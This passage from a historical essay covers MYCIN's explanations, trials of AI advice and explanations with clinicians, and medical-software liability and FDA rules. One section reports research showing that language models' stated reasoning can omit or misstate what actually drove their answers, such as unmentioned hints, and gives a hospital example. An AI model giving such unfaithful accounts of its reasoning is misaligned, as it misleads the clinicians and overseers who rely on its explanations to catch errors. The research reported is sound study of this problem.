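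Under another rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis was taking steroids and there was only circumstantial evidence of the cause, the organism might be *E. coli* or one of two similar bacteria. Steroids weaken the body's defences, so organisms that normally live in it harmlessly can cause disease. The program did not contain this explanation, or even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

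The rules also left out the diagnostic strategy. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in the order the team had entered them, and the alcoholism rule came first. A student could not have learned diagnostic strategy from that order. Some of the ordering was deliberate. The experts who wrote the steroids rule put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" because that is a sensible way to narrow a diagnosis, but MYCIN had no record of that reason.

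A trace can be accurate without justifying the program's conclusions. In one of Clancey's sample consultations, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences, and the doctor answers no. One rule then concludes with complete certainty that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and another concludes from this, with equal certainty, that the patient has not received steroids. The trace shows both steps correctly. But if the doctor had not thought of a recent course of steroids when answering no, the program would have ruled steroids out without asking about them. A doctor who read the trace would see the error.

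Clancey tried to supply the missing reasons for 40 of the rules on bacterial meningitis. An experimental program restated each rule as part of a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholics tend to breathe secretions from the mouth into their lungs and have less resistance to infection.

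Clancey advised against extending MYCIN to reason through that causal story, because doctors often cannot observe the intermediate steps and may infer how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. Experts work from loose associations between clues and organisms, and use the causal story mainly to check that the findings fit together.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that these had clearly played no part in the decision. This casts doubt on the claim that doctors follow consultants because they can check their reasons. Some accepted reasons were also false. Teachers had long told medical students that low sugar in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but the rule was sound and the explanation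 still helped students remember it.

By 1993 Clancey was calling such explanations "post-hoc design rationales" in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. They helped later readers understand why somebody had written a rule, and improve it, but did not prove it correct. In the 1970s Clancey had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what its doctors knew.

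Others at Stanford tried to fit the explanation to the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that MYCIN recommended two drugs together for one dangerous infection without explaining that the drugs reinforce each other. Their experimental program stored chains of causes and gave each concept a score for complexity. Users rated their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentioned the concepts whose complexity was at or just above that level. A user at level 3 learned that an overactive parathyroid gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. A user who asked for more detail also learned that the extra calcium comes from bone and passes into the urine.

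MYCIN had printed the rules as they stood. Shorter explanations required someone to decide what to leave out, and those choices can make an explanation misleading as well as more readable. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations to assure users that the reasoning was logical and to persuade them to take unexpected advice, though such persuasion is good only if the advice is right.

### An untested remedy

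No trial in the 1970s showed that doctors used a program more because it could explain itself. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says the need for explanation "seemed immediately intuitive" and cites the team's later survey as confirmation. But that survey recorded only what doctors said they wanted. The blinded trial of MYCIN did not test the explanations either, since the judges saw only the prescriptions.

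Actual use gives little support to the theory that explanations would overcome clinicians' distrust. Doctors at Leeds received probabilities with no reasoning given, and many used them. MYCIN had polished explanations by late 1976 and never reached the wards, though its other faults would probably have kept it out of use anyway.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Researchers have since tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, which is a more important question than whether clinicians use the programs. Most programs that read medical images are now neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as millions of numbers. They have no rules to print, so a separate procedure has to produce the explanation. For an X-ray, the explanation is often a heatmap that colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer.

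The best-known experiment is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, short descriptions of patients whose lungs were failing and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for a biased model could highlight parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

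| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased predictions far exceeded the benefit from the standard ones, and the heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss. That recovery could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), though the interval also includes a benefit of up to seven points. Two thirds of the clinicians did not know that such models could be systematically biased, so many may not have thought to check which areas the heatmaps highlighted. They also worked through an online survey and had no patient to examine.

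An explanation can even make wrong advice easier to accept. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the film, and others saw similar films from past patients. When the advice was right, physicians with marked films were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those with similar films. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. The marked area made physicians quicker to agree with the advice, whether or not it was correct.

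Written reasons may work better than coloured pictures, because a doctor can disagree with a stated reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, randomly assigned radiologists to different forms of help from a language model. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 per cent more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer's group thought the reasoning had helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. This is the best recent evidence for the MYCIN team's view. But accuracy would also rise if the reasoning only made radiologists readier to accept correct answers, so the result alone does not show how well they rejected wrong ones.

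Training doctors to be critical does not solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in large language model assisted diagnostic reasoning among AI-trained physicians*, ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had just completed 20 hours of training that included how to judge AI output. All of them could consult GPT-4o's advice on six cases, but for half the physicians the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent and the other 84.9 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The trial measured the harm from wrong advice, but it did not compare advice with and without reasons, so it cannot show whether explanations help. Chanda and colleagues found false reliance in 2026, which suggests that stronger models have not removed this danger.

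### Reasons that did not produce the answer

MYCIN's explanations might omit the medical reasons, but they could not describe steps the program had not taken. Most modern explanations lack this strength. Davis and colleagues point out that each rule was itself executable code. The computer ran the rule to reach its conclusion and translated the same rule into English for the doctor.

A language model produces its reasons as it does all its text, by predicting what should come next, and they can differ from the process that led to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it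 described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is closer to MYCIN's trace, because the model takes its own text into account when it produces the answer. But the text can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now several generations old.

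A hospital record is full of such hints. Suppose an earlier doctor has wrongly written "probable pneumonia" in the notes, and a model takes its diagnosis from that note but cites only the cough, the fever and the X-ray as evidence. A doctor reading this explanation would take it for an independent second opinion. Each sentence may be true, and checking them against the patient may turn up a finding that does not fit but will not reveal the influence of the earlier note. Detecting that influence requires deleting the note, running the case again and seeing whether the answer changes.

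## Who would be liable

The MYCIN team thought doctors needed reasons for a program's advice partly because doctors would answer for the results, though no judge had ruled on that. Roy Freed, a lawyer, and Vallbona, a Houston physician, had written about the law of medical computing in the 1960s, Vallbona in *Social and Legal Problems of Automation in Medicine*. The first national American conference on the subject met in Boston in 1974. In 1981 Norris and Szabo wrote in *Removing Some Impediments to Development of America's Third- and Fourth-Generation Health Care* that the conference's topics were still the main ones. They thought doctors and hospitals were at risk both because a program might go wrong and injure a patient and because a patient might suffer if nobody used a program that would have helped.

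### Negligence or a defective product

Most malpractice suits rest on negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury that deserves compensation. The standard of care is the level of skill the law expects of a reasonable practitioner. American courts usually establish it from other doctors' testimony about what the profession does. A doctor's mistake may therefore not be negligent if competent colleagues might have made it too.

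Manufacturers face a harsher rule, called strict liability. A company that sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company took every possible care.

Strict liability applies to products and not to services, so much of the early legal writing was about which of the two a program was. Brannigan and Dayhoff (1981), in *Liability for Personal Injuries Caused by Defective Medical Computer Programs*, expected courts to treat medical programs as products. Freed argued in 1977, as quoted in Mortimer's *Computer-Aided Medicine* (1989), that a printout is equivalent to manufactured goods because a machine produces it by identifiable steps. Another argument is that a programmer can repair a faulty program as a mechanic repairs a machine, but nobody can repair a finished consultation. The argument for treating programs as services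 is that a program such as MYCIN does the work of a specialist, and specialists sell services.

Mortimer proposed that liability depend on how a program reached its user, and compared programs to suits. One that a company sells unaltered to hundreds of hospitals is like a suit off the rack, and should count as a product. A program written for a single hospital is like a tailor's work, and its author should be liable only for negligence. The main reason is that a company with many customers can spread the cost of injuries among them, while a programmer with one customer can't. If a program causes one injury a year, costing a million dollars, a company with 500 customers can cover that by charging each of them 2,000 dollars more.

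Mortimer also asked why the maker of a program that practises medicine should meet a higher standard than doctors do. Norris and Szabo worried that the maker of a diagnostic program might find it even harder to get insurance than American doctors in risky specialties, many of whom already had trouble. Strict liability could then keep some programs off the market, while a more lenient rule would leave some injured patients without compensation.

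Strict liability might also have covered fewer errors than its supporters hoped. Courts applied it most readily to manufacturing defects, where the product differs from its own design, and often judged designs by a standard close to negligence. If MYCIN's specialists had agreed on a strength of 0.7 for the *Bacteroides* rule and a typist had entered 0.07, the error would have been a manufacturing defect. If the specialists had been wrong about 0.7, it would have been a design defect, and the patient would have had to show that a better design was reasonably available. Most of the faults that critics found in the programs of the 1970s, such as counting related findings twice, were design faults.

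A product can be defective even if the information in it is accurate. Brannigan and Dayhoff cite a 1981 federal appeals court ruling against Jeppesen, a publisher of aviation charts. The data on the chart in question were correct, but the graphic presentation misled its users. By the same reasoning, a patient's lawyer might have objected to the MYCIN display that listed a result as established when the program had given it a certainty of only 0.8.

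### The doctor in between

Because a doctor stood between the program and the patient, the program's makers could hope that the doctor would take most of the blame. American courts already reasoned this way about prescription drugs. A drug company generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary", and the doctor then decides what suits the patient.

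Norris and Szabo expected most courts to require doctors to keep relying mainly on their own judgment, as they had to when interpreting laboratory results. Brannigan and Dayhoff, as Mortimer reports them, compared a program to a navigator's chart. The navigator may trust the data on it but is still responsible for steering. If a program is supposed to flag abnormal test results, a doctor may reasonably trust its flags, but the doctor has to account for any unusual susceptibility in the patient that the program does not cover.

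A doctor would not normally be liable for a hidden fault in the machine. In *Magrine v. Krasnica*, a New Jersey case from 1967, a hypodermic needle broke in a dental patient's jaw. The court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable, because the dentist was no better placed than the patient to discover the defect and had not put the needle on the market. Doctors using a program they bought are in much the same position.

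Hospitals were more exposed to liability. Brannigan and Dayhoff thought a hospital that wrote its own program would count as the program's manufacturer. Warner's heart program and the HELP system both came from groups working in the hospitals where doctors used them, so under this theory the most inventive hospitals would have carried the largest risk.

### One patient, four versions

Suppose a patient with appendicitis arrives at an American hospital in the 1980s. The hospital has bought a diagnostic program. The program can correctly diagnose appendicitis or wrongly diagnose non-specific pain, and the surgeon can follow or override the diagnosis.

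| Program | Surgeon | Result | Possible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Operates in time | None over the diagnosis |
| Right | Overrides | Sends the patient home; the appendix bursts | Surgeon for negligence; hospital as the surgeon's employer |
| Wrong | Follows | Sends the patient home; the appendix bursts | Surgeon for relying on it unreasonably; hospital for choosing or maintaining it badly; maker for a defect |
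| Wrong | Overrides | Operates in time | None, since nobody is hurt |

When the surgeon overrides correct advice, the maker has done nothing wrong, and the surgeon is not automatically negligent. The jury has to decide whether a reasonable surgeon who had examined this patient could have sent them home. But the patient's lawyer now has a printout, made before the harm, that names the right diagnosis. Without the program, the same mistake would have left no such evidence. The surgeon's best defence would be the program's record. After Sutton's tests in Scotland, for instance, a surgeon there could have shown that the Leeds program was right less often than the doctors were.

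When a surgeon follows wrong advice from a program, the patient can sue the surgeon, the hospital and the program's maker. A surgeon who ignored obvious tenderness because the printout was reassuring would probably lose. The hospital might be negligent if it had installed a program that used another city's disease frequencies and never checked them, which was a known danger with the Leeds system. The maker would be strictly liable if someone had mistyped a frequency.

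But an injured patient might also get nothing. Suppose the program correctly put the probability of appendicitis at 10 per cent, the surgeon made a reasonable decision, and the patient was the one in ten who had the disease. To win against the maker, the patient would have to prove that the true probability was higher, say 30 per cent, which would require the records of many similar patients. Mortimer thought even a straightforward error would be hard for an injured person to find among thousands of lines of code, and doubted that courts would infer carelessness from the mistake alone.

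A surgeon who thought only about lawsuits would see a risk in consulting the program. Overriding it would leave damaging evidence if the program was right, and following it would not be a complete defence if it was wrong. The surgeon could avoid both risks by never consulting it, unless a court decided that failing to consult it was negligent too.

### Negligent for not asking

Lawyers based the possibility that a clinician could be liable for not using a computer on a case about tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports that should have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed the custom of the trade. In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned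 Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that an entire trade might have "unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

The Supreme Court of Washington applied the same idea to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case about glaucoma, the disease that CASNET diagnosed. Barbara Helling had seen the same two ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The judges nevertheless found the doctors negligent as a matter of law, reasoning that the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and that even one patient in 25,000 was entitled to its protection.

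Justice Robert Utter agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought it illogical to say that doctors who had taken all the usual precautions had been careless. He thought the ruling resembled strict liability and preferred to call it that. Neither opinion discussed what testing everyone would involve. If the test wrongly flagged one healthy person in a hundred, doctors would send about 250 healthy people for further tests for every case they found. Washington's legislature tried to undo the ruling a year later, and courts elsewhere seldom followed it.

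Bigelow (1977) noted that others had proposed a duty to use a computer in high-risk situations, but that no case had explicitly recognised one. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, thought courts might require doctors to consult diagnostic computers once these were ready for clinical use. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in Medicine: Liability Issues for Physicians*, argued that a doctor might be liable for not using even an uncommon technology if it was accessible and reduced the patient's risk. Mortimer thought a doctor might one day be liable for rejecting an expert system's advice, because such systems could prove more reliable than human judgment.

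Norris and Szabo cited both cases and still called the chance of liability for not using a computer "relatively remote", because nobody sold reliable, low-cost systems for diagnosis and treatment. The facts support them, since an ordinary hospital in 1979 could not buy MYCIN or INTERNIST-1 the way a tug owner in 1928 could buy a radio. The pressure test also gave a quick measurement, whereas MYCIN took up to an hour and gave advice that specialists often disputed. Bleich's acid-balance program or McDonald's reminders would have made a better case for a duty to use a computer, but these were also local projects.

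### Whether the law kept doctors away

Brannigan and Dayhoff wrote in 1981 that no court had addressed injuries from defective medical programs. In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985), Randolph Miller, who programmed INTERNIST-1, the philosopher Schaffner and the law professor Meisel asked when doctors should use such programs, who should use them, and what legal status their advice had. They found few if any definitive answers. Four years later Mortimer could still cite no case. Software did injure patients between 1985 and 1987, when the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six people and killed some of them. But the machine delivered treatment rather than advice, and the lawsuits ended in settlements, which set no precedent.

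Doctors may have feared lawsuits despite the lack of cases. They mentioned legal problems in *Why doctors don't use computers* along with several other worries, so their answers don't show how much the law alone mattered. Doctors also accepted computer-read electrocardiograms and automated laboratory results, although a mistake in either could bring a lawsuit. MYCIN's builders gave practical reasons for leaving it in the laboratory. Fear of liability probably added a little to the reluctance of doctors who already had better reasons not to use the programs.

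Concern about liability may have had more effect on companies and hospitals, which would have had to sell, insure and maintain the programs. Firm evidence is lacking here too, because few companies were trying to sell consultation programs in the 1970s. Legal thinking most clearly influenced the kind of product developers offered. A program that gives advice and leaves the decision to a doctor is legally safer for its maker than one that decides, and American regulators soon made this distinction official.

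### From "competent human intervention" to a reviewable basis

Since 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices, which include products intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 1987 it published a draft policy on software. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, companies could sell programs without notifying the agency if the programs left an opportunity for "competent human intervention". The policy also exempted doctors who wrote programs for their own practices, and programs for teaching and non-clinical research. A 1989 draft repeated the policy. *Genetic database software as medical devices* states that expert systems were exempt only if a person could use clinical judgment to check the output before it affected anyone's health.

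That described nearly every consultation program of the 1970s, and it also fitted the doctors' own ethics. Miller and two colleagues later listed it as a principle of their field that software should not overrule a human decision (Goodman, Cushman and Miller, 2014, in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*).

Congress turned a version of the exception into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. Software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

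- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram tracing.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with general information such as guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

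The last condition is a legal test of the kind of explanation the MYCIN team argued for, though MYCIN might not pass it. The FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the agency holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Meningitis is urgent, so MYCIN's advice on treating it, which produced the program's best-known result, would probably make MYCIN a device. By contrast, HELP's warning about digoxin and low potassium appears almost unchanged in the FDA's list of exempt functions. Software that reads electrocardiograms or X-rays remains a device, however well it explains its conclusions.

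The rules have loosened since the 2022 guidance, which treated software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA now chooses not to enforce the law when only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency could reverse that choice without new legislation. It treats some risk scores the same way. A program may estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours still falls under the agency's oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome the clarity but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

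The FDA also asks for less explanation than before. An early draft of its guidance expected users to be able to reach the same recommendation independently. The current version recommends a plain-language summary of the general method, the data and the validation studies, along with relevant facts about the patient. A company could supply all this for a large language model even if no one could trace how the model reached a particular answer. *Genetic database software as medical devices* had already warned that inscrutable algorithms weaken an exception that depends on human checking. The experiments with heatmaps and planted errors support that warning, since clinicians who were free to reject bad advice often followed it. The guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, but treats it mainly as a reason to regulate highly automated or urgent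 uses.

In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments from patients, care providers and companies by November.

Exemption from FDA regulation does not protect anyone from a lawsuit, and in some ways it leaves a company more exposed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that full premarket approval by the FDA blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. The maker of an exempt program lacks this protection and depends on the argument that the doctor made the decision.

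### Europe's new rule and AI advice in court

Other regulators have also relied on the doctor's judgment. In Australia, *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* finds that the clinician's independent judgment helps shield software developers from regulatory attention. European device law covers more software. Programs that inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment fall into at least the second-lowest risk class, and into the highest if an error could cause death. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses the maker's intent to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it, while the software's actual influence depends on how users behave.

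The European Union has settled, for compensation claims, the question that Freed, Brannigan and Dayhoff debated. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, defines software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's machines or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Patients must still prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but a judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect or the link if the patient shows that it is likely. These rules would have answered much of Mortimer's worry about finding an error among thousands of lines of code.

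In the appendicitis case, the directive would mainly help the patient whose surgeon followed wrong advice. It would help less if the program had correctly estimated a 10 per cent risk, because an unlucky outcome doesn't show a defect. It would not help the patient whose surgeon overrode correct advice, since claims against doctors still depend on each country's law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

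Courts have so far decided very little about AI advice to doctors, so the best evidence on how juries might react comes from experiments. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer reported one in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of either standard or unusual care. Participants judged doctors who were advised to give standard care more favorably if they accepted the advice. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no comparable benefit. Participants apparently did not judge doctors harshly just for taking a computer's advice.

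A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a situation similar to that of the surgeon who overrides correct advice. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, nearly three quarters sided with the patient when AI software had spotted the abnormality, compared with half when the software had missed it too. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the researchers also told them how often the software raised false alarms.
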